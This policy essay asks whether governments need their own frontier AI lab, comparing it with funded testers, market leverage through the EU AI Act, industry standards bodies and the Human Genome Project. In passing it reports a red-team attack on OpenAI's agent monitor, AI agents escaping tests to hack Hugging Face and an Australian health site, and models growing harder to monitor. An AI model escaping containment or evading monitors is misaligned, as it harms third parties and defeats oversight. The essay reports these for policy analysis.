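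Close access has still produced findings that outsiders could hardly have reached alone. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found several new weaknesses. The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was less satisfactory. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days on site and more material than they could read. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A public lab with a large staff could help by providing more people to read the material.

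Placing six examiners at each of five frontier developers would not cost much. At AISI's highest technical pay, salaries for all 30 would come to £4.35 million a year. Public money would also avoid the awkwardness of a company paying its own examiner. The companies would still have to let the examiners in, and they might prefer a small non-profit to an arm of several foreign governments.

### What access cannot buy

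AISI's whole budget is less than 1 per cent of what CFG's proposed frontier lab would spend, yet AISI gets access to systems that the lab might not match for a year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that even a non-profit can get access to unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. If governments want a joint lab mainly to learn what the strongest systems can do, they should pay for testers first.

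This approach is weak because companies can withdraw access. Anthropic's pause in cyber testing was probably sensible, but outside testers lost access just when they had most reason to look. A developer can also replace a model, and outsiders then can't repeat an old test unless the company keeps the earlier version available. A public lab's own model, or an open-weight one it has downloaded, remains available to it. This matters a great deal for research that needs the same system for two years, but rather little for a warning about a model coming out next month.

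Access also gives a tester no say in what the company builds. AISI can report that a model is dangerous and OpenAI can fix the fault, but AISI cannot ask for a smaller model that is easier to supervise, or for one that works well in Finnish. Testing also does not reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, which is the main reason Abecassis and colleagues give for building models. ENISA can examine Mythos 5 as closely as Anthropic allows, but that does not give any European hospital the right to use it.

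Testing itself has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. A government that trained its own frontier model would face the same problem when deciding whether to release it, though it would have more time to run tests.

### Would a lab that builds make a better tester?

There is a reasonable case that building its own models would help a lab make better use of early access. Someone who has managed a training run knows which records to ask for and is more likely to notice when one is missing. This experience helps most with work like METR's assessment at OpenAI, which involves checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) and records of what the model did as it learned, and less with tests that only need the finished model. A lab with its own models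 could also get its tests working before a developer's five-day access window opened, and then spend the whole window on results.

But a lab doesn't need to train a frontier model to get these benefits. It can debug its tests on an open-weight model and learn what training records look like by training small models. It can also hire people from frontier developers, as AISI has. AISI and METR have had some of the deepest access of any outsiders, and neither trains frontier models. A large training run would keep the staff's knowledge more current, but it would be a very expensive way to improve tests.

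Training its own models would probably hurt a public lab's bargaining position more than help it. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. One remedy under discussion would stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other firms. A public lab that trained competing models would itself be a rival. Developers would have another reason to keep EFAI's testers out, because its commercial partners include a maker of AI chips.

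The lab could threaten to rely on its own model if a company refused access, but a company would not take this seriously from a lab that was a year behind. Governments have better ways to get access, and these don't require owning a strong model. They can offer secret intelligence about weapons, which a company needs to test its safeguards properly. They can also demand access by law, as the EU's AI Office can.

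A public lab that wanted to both train its own models and test companies' private ones could assign the work to separate teams. METR's team at Anthropic is a precedent, because even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. In a public lab, the builders could teach the testers anything before they entered a company, but the testers could not tell the builders what they learned there. Testing would still get most of the benefit of having builders in the same lab, since that benefit comes from what builders teach testers. The builders would gain nothing from the early access, so a government that hoped to use it to help its own lab catch up would have to drop that plan or expect the companies to refuse.

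## Does a lab that trails lose its say in setting norms?

A government with early access can learn what a company has built without gaining any say in what the company does next. The company's next steps depend on norms, including laws, technical standards and voluntary promises. Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint lab to give its members more influence over these norms, while critics expect a lab that trails the frontier to have very little influence.

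Influence over norms can come from at least four sources. A developer can set a technical example by trying a practice on its own models. An organisation can offer expertise, for instance in testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A state can let companies sell in its market only if they follow its rules, as the EU does. Someone with enough standing can convene the people who would have to agree. Of these, only setting a technical example clearly requires frontier models. Convening doesn't require a government. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), King Charles brought frontier AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September and urged the industry to establish controls.

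### How capability thresholds became law

Capability thresholds show how far a technical example can spread. A threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop. The idea went from company policy to state law in two years.

| Date | Document | Who chooses the thresholds | What crossing one requires |
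|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", counting safeguards |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit | Each of 16 companies | No development or release if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds |
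| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Each large developer | Whatever the developer's published framework requires, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to California's SB 53. SB 53 sets some thresholds itself. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it lets each company decide how capable a model must be before extra safeguards apply.

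That choice was the main thing the companies gained by being first. They can also change what they chose. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its risk categories and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons. The companies also gained a law that was easy for them to follow. Anthropic supported it partly because it would formalise what leading developers already did.

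Organisations without frontier models did much of the work, though. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, with originating the approach, and it modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that US public agencies drew up for laboratories handling dangerous germs. The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit. Anthropic's distinctive contribution was to adopt the policy while it had a strong model to sell, when keeping its promise might require a sacrifice. A public lab two years behind could have published the same document in 2023, but its promise would not have required any sacrifice until much later. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The public lab would reach that point only in about 2027, when it would be copying the companies.

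A trailing lab can still set an example with practices that don't depend on how capable its models are. Suppose it let outside inspectors record everything in a training run and found that this added 3 per cent to the cost. Companies would find it harder to call such inspections impractical, although they could reply that they have more secrets to protect. The public genome project had this kind of influence through its data-sharing rules.

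### How much expertise requires a frontier model?

A recent proposal from OpenAI helps to separate the expertise that needs frontier models from the expertise that doesn't. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. As Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports, he wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

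exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

A public lab well behind the frontier could do a lot to make this measure usable. It could choose the test text and keep it secret, so that no developer could train on it. It could also correct for the different ways companies divide text into tokens, which make their raw scores hard to compare. To check a company's score, it would need the probabilities the company's model assigns to the text, but not the model's weights.

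Choosing the limit is harder, because someone has to test both models to learn what one with a perplexity of 5 can do that one with a perplexity of 6 cannot. If only OpenAI has the better model, OpenAI either chooses the limit or decides who else can learn enough to choose it. A lab therefore needs access to frontier models to develop this expertise, but it doesn't need to own one.

Governments already rely on testers to help set norms. At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise, and Japan's prime minister cited the work of her country's equivalent, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Companies value testers too. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the three companies discussed scientific advisers for a planned standards body,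 including Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. Neither organisation trains frontier models. But Barnes and Christiano both used to work at OpenAI, and Christiano recently joined the board of its foundation, so they are weak evidence that someone with no ties to a frontier lab could gain the same standing.

### The companies' own standards body

Those discussions concern a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) traces the idea to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic.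 The fuller details come from a report in The Information based on unnamed sources.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. It would also decide what qualifications independent auditors need. The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself alongside CAISI, which some members think has too few resources.

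No public body appears to have a seat on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies behind it first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House told the companies to agree among themselves before the government got involved. Several possible leaders of SAFA have worked in government, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but they would not represent it. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027, but no launch had been confirmed as of early December.

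Without government oversight, SAFA would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could presumably leave. The companies might also breach competition law by agreeing to limit their products. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", or protecting the companies from new rivals. If governments wrote the standards, competitors would not have to agree on them among themselves, which is a good argument for public bodies to take part whether or not they own a lab.

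SAFA could matter a great deal even if membership stays voluntary, because lawmakers may copy its standards, as California copied the companies' frameworks. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that some in the industry worry this could keep competitors out, especially developers of open-weight models.

Fixed compliance costs might burden a public lab more than its larger rivals. On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, complained that big labs can absorb such costs. If compliance cost €10 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of a €10 billion annual budget but 5 per cent of EFAI's, assuming EFAI has €200 million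 a year. Exempting weaker models would postpone that cost until EFAI's models became more capable.

### The Call for Control

Governments without frontier developers have mostly relied on their power to convene. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the statement's 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all headquartered outside the signatory countries, and the US, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026).

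The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". In an interview, Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency analyses nuclear samples in its laboratories but doesn't build reactors or weapons, so the comparison is a better argument for a public testing lab than for one that trains frontier models.

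The statement is not binding. Its signatories adopted an idea that Anthropic had made prominent three years earlier and left the thresholds for later negotiation.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the initiative and repeated its request for an institution (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). In the most concrete follow-up, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration with ten companies at the Paris meeting in November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September statement among the efforts it builds on, and every signatory country except France had backed that statement at its launch.

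The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models, improve warnings about serious incidents and put non-sensitive test results in a public repository. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Leaders had requested mandatory testing in September, but it became a voluntary promise, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta, China and the US did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks.

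Australia went further the next day. Its prime minister, who had signed the September statement, announced that frontier AI companies that want to operate there would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, but the government has not published a bill, a starting date or a definition of which models count. A government can set conditions like these on access to its market without owning a model.

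The September statement probably helped to build agreement on these measures, but it was not their only cause, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed. The Paris meeting also continued talks from the G7 summit in June, and Australia had its own reason to act because an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health website.

The companies could still shape how these promises work in practice. Both the September statement and the Paris declaration refer to "qualified" evaluators, and SAFA plans to decide who is qualified. If governments want their own testers to count as qualified, they need to agree on the qualifications before SAFA's version becomes the default. AISI and similar institutes have the experience to write these qualifications.

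### Would building models make members rule-makers?

Events in 2026 support the claim by Abecassis and colleagues that a partnership could have influence without dominating the frontier, but they are a poor argument for building a lab. Norway and Finland won the support of 18 other countries, and Australia began drafting rules, without a joint frontier model. If governments mainly want to influence norms, a diplomatic campaign and a good testing institute cost far less than CFG's €30–35 billion.

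The memo also claims that "collective frontier capabilities" will turn members into rule-makers. A lab that trails lacks those capabilities, so it could fail to deliver this benefit even if the claim is correct. Companies that build models without leading the field don't automatically get a say either. Microsoft helped to found an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not one of the three companies planning SAFA. The planners don't expect to include Meta in the first round of evaluations. Weaker models may not be the reason, though, because Meta's chief executive had publicly opposed new AI regulation and SAFA's membership isn't settled.

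A state gets more influence from having legal jurisdiction over a frontier company than from owning a lab that trails. The US government could stall the public version of SAFA because the companies wanted its backing. At Seoul, the companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their "home governments" where appropriate. None of the leading companies is based in Finland or Kenya, and a joint lab would not change that.

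A lab could help its members less directly by making it easier for them to refuse a company's model. Suppose the best company model is worth 100 to a country each year, the best open-weight model is worth 70 and the public lab's model is worth 80. If the company threatens to leave over a new rule, the country stands to lose 20 with the public lab's model instead of 30 without it, so it can insist on a stricter rule. But the lab adds no bargaining power if its model is worse than the open-weight one, which is likely for a lab a year behind. It would become useful again if foreign developers stopped releasing their best weights and the free alternatives fell behind the public model.

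## What does the European Union show about making rules without a leading AI lab?

A government can also use the size of its market as leverage over AI companies, and the European Union has tried this on a larger scale than anyone else. It has about 450 million consumers, a detailed AI law and no company at the frontier. If rule-makers need a leading lab of their own, the EU's rules should have little effect on the leading companies, although the rules could also fail for other reasons.

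### How EU rules spread

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it in 2012 and later set out five conditions for it. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, and rules stricter than other countries'. It must also regulate something that can't move elsewhere, which usually includes consumers but often excludes capital. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make a separate European product.

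*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two ways EU rules spread abroad. Companies follow them in countries that don't require it (the de facto effect), and other governments copy them into their own law (the de jure effect). The EU's data protection law of 2018 had both effects. The paper cites a finding that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users two of the law's main rights, and it counts six countries that had adopted similar rules, including Japan and Argentina.

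They also describe the choice a company faces once it has decided to stay in Europe and has paid to make a compliant product. It will sell that product everywhere if

*D* + *F* > (*R*ₙ − *R*꜀) + (*V*꜀ − *V*ₙ).

Here *D* is the cost of maintaining a second, non-compliant version, and *F* is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' rules. *R*ₙ and *R*꜀ are the revenues that the non-compliant and compliant versions would earn outside the EU, and *V*ₙ and *V*꜀ are the running costs of compliance for each.

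Suppose a second version costs €500 million a year to maintain, *F* is zero, and compliance adds €50 million a year to running costs abroad. A company with €40 billion of revenue outside Europe will sell one version everywhere as long as compliance reduces that revenue by less than €450 million, or about 1.1 per cent. Rules about documents and security could easily stay below that limit, but a rule that made a model noticeably less useful to American programmers probably would not.

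### Do the conditions hold for general-purpose AI?

The size of the EU's market helps its AI rules spread abroad through the Brussels effect, which depends on customers. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market using AI spending, software sales and economic output in turn, and got figures between 15 and 22 per cent. Even the lowest figure is three times the EU's share of the world's AI computing power, so the EU is much more important as a customer than as a builder. The dominance of a few multinational companies also helps, because each has enough European revenue to justify the fixed cost of compliance.

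European users cannot easily leave the EU market, but developers can withhold their products from it. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding models hurts European businesses more as the best models improve.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to be stricter than American ones. They are stricter than federal law, but not than every state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies before a model is on the market.

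Whether companies can confine compliance to Europe depends on the duty.

| Duty for the most capable models | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training content | No, because anyone can read it |
| Protect the weights from theft | Hardly, because the same weights serve every market |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because the results describe the same model |
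| Filter harmful requests | Yes, with different filters for European users |
| Report serious incidents to the EU | Yes |

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these models, which they called foundation models. They said it would depend on whether the final Act covered such models, how large the market for "high-risk" uses became, and whether compliance required changes early in development. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models, so the forecast relied mainly on developers adapting the models for customers in regulated fields such as hiring. That route is still untested because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers later added rules directly covering foundation models, and several of these are hard to follow in only one region, which the forecast required for a de facto effect.

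### The duties and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with weapons. To do so, they must test and secure the models and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

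The Act presumes that a model belongs to the advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold has dated quickly, since it is half of what GPT-4 took, and EUROPA could use four times as much while being years behind the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Until it does, the threshold errs on the side of caution, but some of the burden falls on developers behind the frontier whose models pose little extra risk.

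The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners commented. The Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months late. Companies that sign it have a recognised way to show that they comply, while others have to show it another way.

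Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Both xAI and Meta must still comply with the law.

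The signatures are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than they look, because the leading companies' own risk frameworks already included much of what the safety chapter requires. The Code did add some requirements, such as a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Companies seem to have been slower to publish detailed summaries of their training content, the duty with the least precedent in their own practice. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission wrote to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published these summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance. Some may be small firms that had not realised the rules applied to them.

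There is only thin evidence of governments copying the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a "high-impact" category that resembles the EU's high-risk one, and it imposes safety duties on models above a compute threshold. Siegmann and Anderljung thought US federal adoption was much less likely, and so far they have been right. The EU is now trying negotiation. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

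### What the Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the AI Act through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates. Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. Providers of generative AI systems that were already on sale also got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content.

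The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. In September 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that she opposed a delay but that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*).

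Political pressure also contributed to the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's main report on competitiveness, called for a pause of the high-risk rules. President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. It is hard to say how much each contributed, since the late standards also gave opponents of the Act a respectable reason for delay.

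The Omnibus delayed the EU's rules for AI uses like hiring, where a leading lab would have helped very little, but left the rules for frontier models on schedule. This suggests that a lack of frontier expertise didn't cause the delay, since it should have affected the frontier rules first. However, those rules may have been easier to keep because they affect few companies and cost them less.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December and that the Commission wrote to Google, Apple and Meta the same day about such apps on their services. The letters relied on an older law, the Digital Services Act, which also depends on market access.

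### The first enforcement test

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. These powers range from less to more severe, in steps.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Require documents and explanations from a provider |
| Evaluation | Examine the model, with access that the provider has to give |
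| Corrective measures | Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | Take up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. By late November, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information.

It began with that power soon after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the questions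 harder than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia.

In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (*'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

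Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, gives the fullest account. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

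Under the official's reading, a company could run a careless test legally and break the law only when an agent escaped, even though useful precautions, such as cutting the test network off from the internet, have to be in place beforehand. The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before release, so some duties clearly begin early. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised in the Code to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale, so it gives little protection to a company that was testing a model it already sold.

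DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports Virkkunen saying in Lisbon on 9 November that all the main companies had answered the August requests, which were about their security and testing in general. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

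Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission did not have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), formal investigations are possible, but she did not announce one.

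Fourteen weeks passed between the officials' comments on 31 July and the detailed questions of 6 November, which is slow for an industry whose models change every few months. But Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, whose country is home to both companies, sent them formal demands for documents on 14 October. That was only about three weeks before the EU's questions, so the EU's distance from the frontier probably explains little of the delay.

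### How much expertise does the AI Office have?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, takes the staff figures from Virkkunen's reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked after the news about Mythos whether the EU could enforce its rules.

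Forty people is a small staff for this job. Placing a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, at each of five developers would take 30 of them and leave about ten for everything else. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

Outside experts can partly make up for the lack of a leading lab. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 specialists to advise on general-purpose models. According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and the panel met on 9 October to discuss loss of control and self-improving AI systems. Members warned that leading labs were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. The panel could identify these problems without a European frontier lab, but academics with other jobs cannot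 spend months checking one company's records.

Someone needs to check providers' claims. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Checking a claim about computing power takes good engineers and access to records. Suppose a company says it trained a model with 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run should have taken roughly 70 million chip-hours, which an inspector can compare with the cluster's logs and electricity bills.

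Sixty more specialists at AISI's top technical pay would cost only £8.7 million a year, although EU pay rules might make them hard to recruit.

### What did the missing lab cost?

The strongest argument that the EU loses something by having no leading lab is about early access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued in May that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access, and that having no frontier company made this worse. But the EU's powers to demand access did not start until August, so for most of its long wait for Mythos it could only ask. Britain had no such powers either, yet AISI got the model first. The AI Office can now require access for an evaluation, and how companies respond to its first attempt will be much better evidence of whether lacking a frontier company limits the EU's access.

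The EU's lack of a leading AI lab may have contributed to the testing exemption, but legislators could have written a narrower one with the information they had. People who worked with the newest models might have warned them that an AI system can do harm before anyone sells it. That idea was already public when the EU agreed the Act in December 2023, because Anthropic's first scaling policy provided for pauses in development. Legislators also wanted to protect research.

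Owning a lab might have made the EU's rules weaker. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany hoped that their young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with the American ones. A joint public lab would give its member states a similar reason to resist costly rules, unless they exempted the lab, which would invite complaints of favouritism from companies.

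There is still a good case that the EU's influence is shallow. Companies devised many of the safety practices in the Code and supply most of the evidence about whether they comply. Their lawyers may persuade a court that the Act does not cover an escape from a test. The threshold for advanced models was out of date within a few years. On this reading, a regulator behind the frontier writes rules based on what the leading companies already do and learns about new problems from press reports.

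However, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a European code, reported incidents to a European office and answered its questions, although neither company is European. They had good commercial reasons, because they faced possible large fines and could have lost access to perhaps 15 per cent or more of the world market. The EU got this cooperation through its market and its laws, and it would have had both even if Europe had never trained a language model.

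The EU has so far used the size of its market to get documents and promises from AI companies, which is roughly what the Brussels effect predicts for duties that cost companies little. Nobody knows whether the EU could also use it to make a company delay or withdraw its best model, because the Commission has not tried. A company facing such an order would compare its European revenue with the cost of obeying, and the EU would have to consider what its own businesses would lose without the model.

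## What happened to earlier public projects with faster private rivals?

Three earlier public projects did their own technical work while private rivals moved faster, whereas the EU has tried to influence AI companies without building a leading model. The Human Genome Project (HGP) raced the company Celera to read human DNA. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has fallen years behind schedule while dozens of companies design their own reactors. BLOOM, an open language model, came out in 2022, two years after the OpenAI model it most resembled. Each project risked losing staff, knowledge or influence over norms to its rivals, but also had a chance to change what they did.

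### The Bermuda rules

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, and laboratories in six countries eventually took part. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing (determining the order of the chemical letters in human DNA).

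In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed on rules for sharing the results. Laboratories would post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably each day, and send finished sequences to public databases at once. Earlier US policy had given them six months. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who proposed the rules, had already shared data this way while sequencing a nematode worm. Daily release helped laboratories avoid duplicating each other's work and spot errors early. It also made genes of unknown function harder to patent.

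Some scientists objected. Maynard Olson, who led one of the American groups, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machine was working properly. Centres did not always follow the rules either, and in 1997 some still released data only once a quarter.

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could press other countries to accept the rules because they could have sequenced the whole genome without those countries' help. Germany had promised its drug companies up to three months of privileged access to new data. In March 1997, Francis Collins of the NIH and Aristides Patrinos of the US Department of Energy warned the German research ministry that keeping this arrangement would exclude its programme from the HGP. By the 1998 meeting, the ministry had ended the arrangement for the laboratories doing the sequencing.

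The HGP led its field when it set these norms, because Celera did not exist yet. A public AI lab a year behind OpenAI could not threaten countries with exclusion in the same way, because a country that left would lose much less.

### Celera's challenge

In May 1998, the scientists Craig Venter and Mark Adams announced plans for the company that became Celera. It planned to sequence the human genome within three years, while the public Human Genome Project (HGP) was aiming for 2005. The HGP first mapped the genome and then sequenced it piece by piece. Celera would skip the maps, break the DNA into random fragments and use computers to reassemble them from their overlaps.

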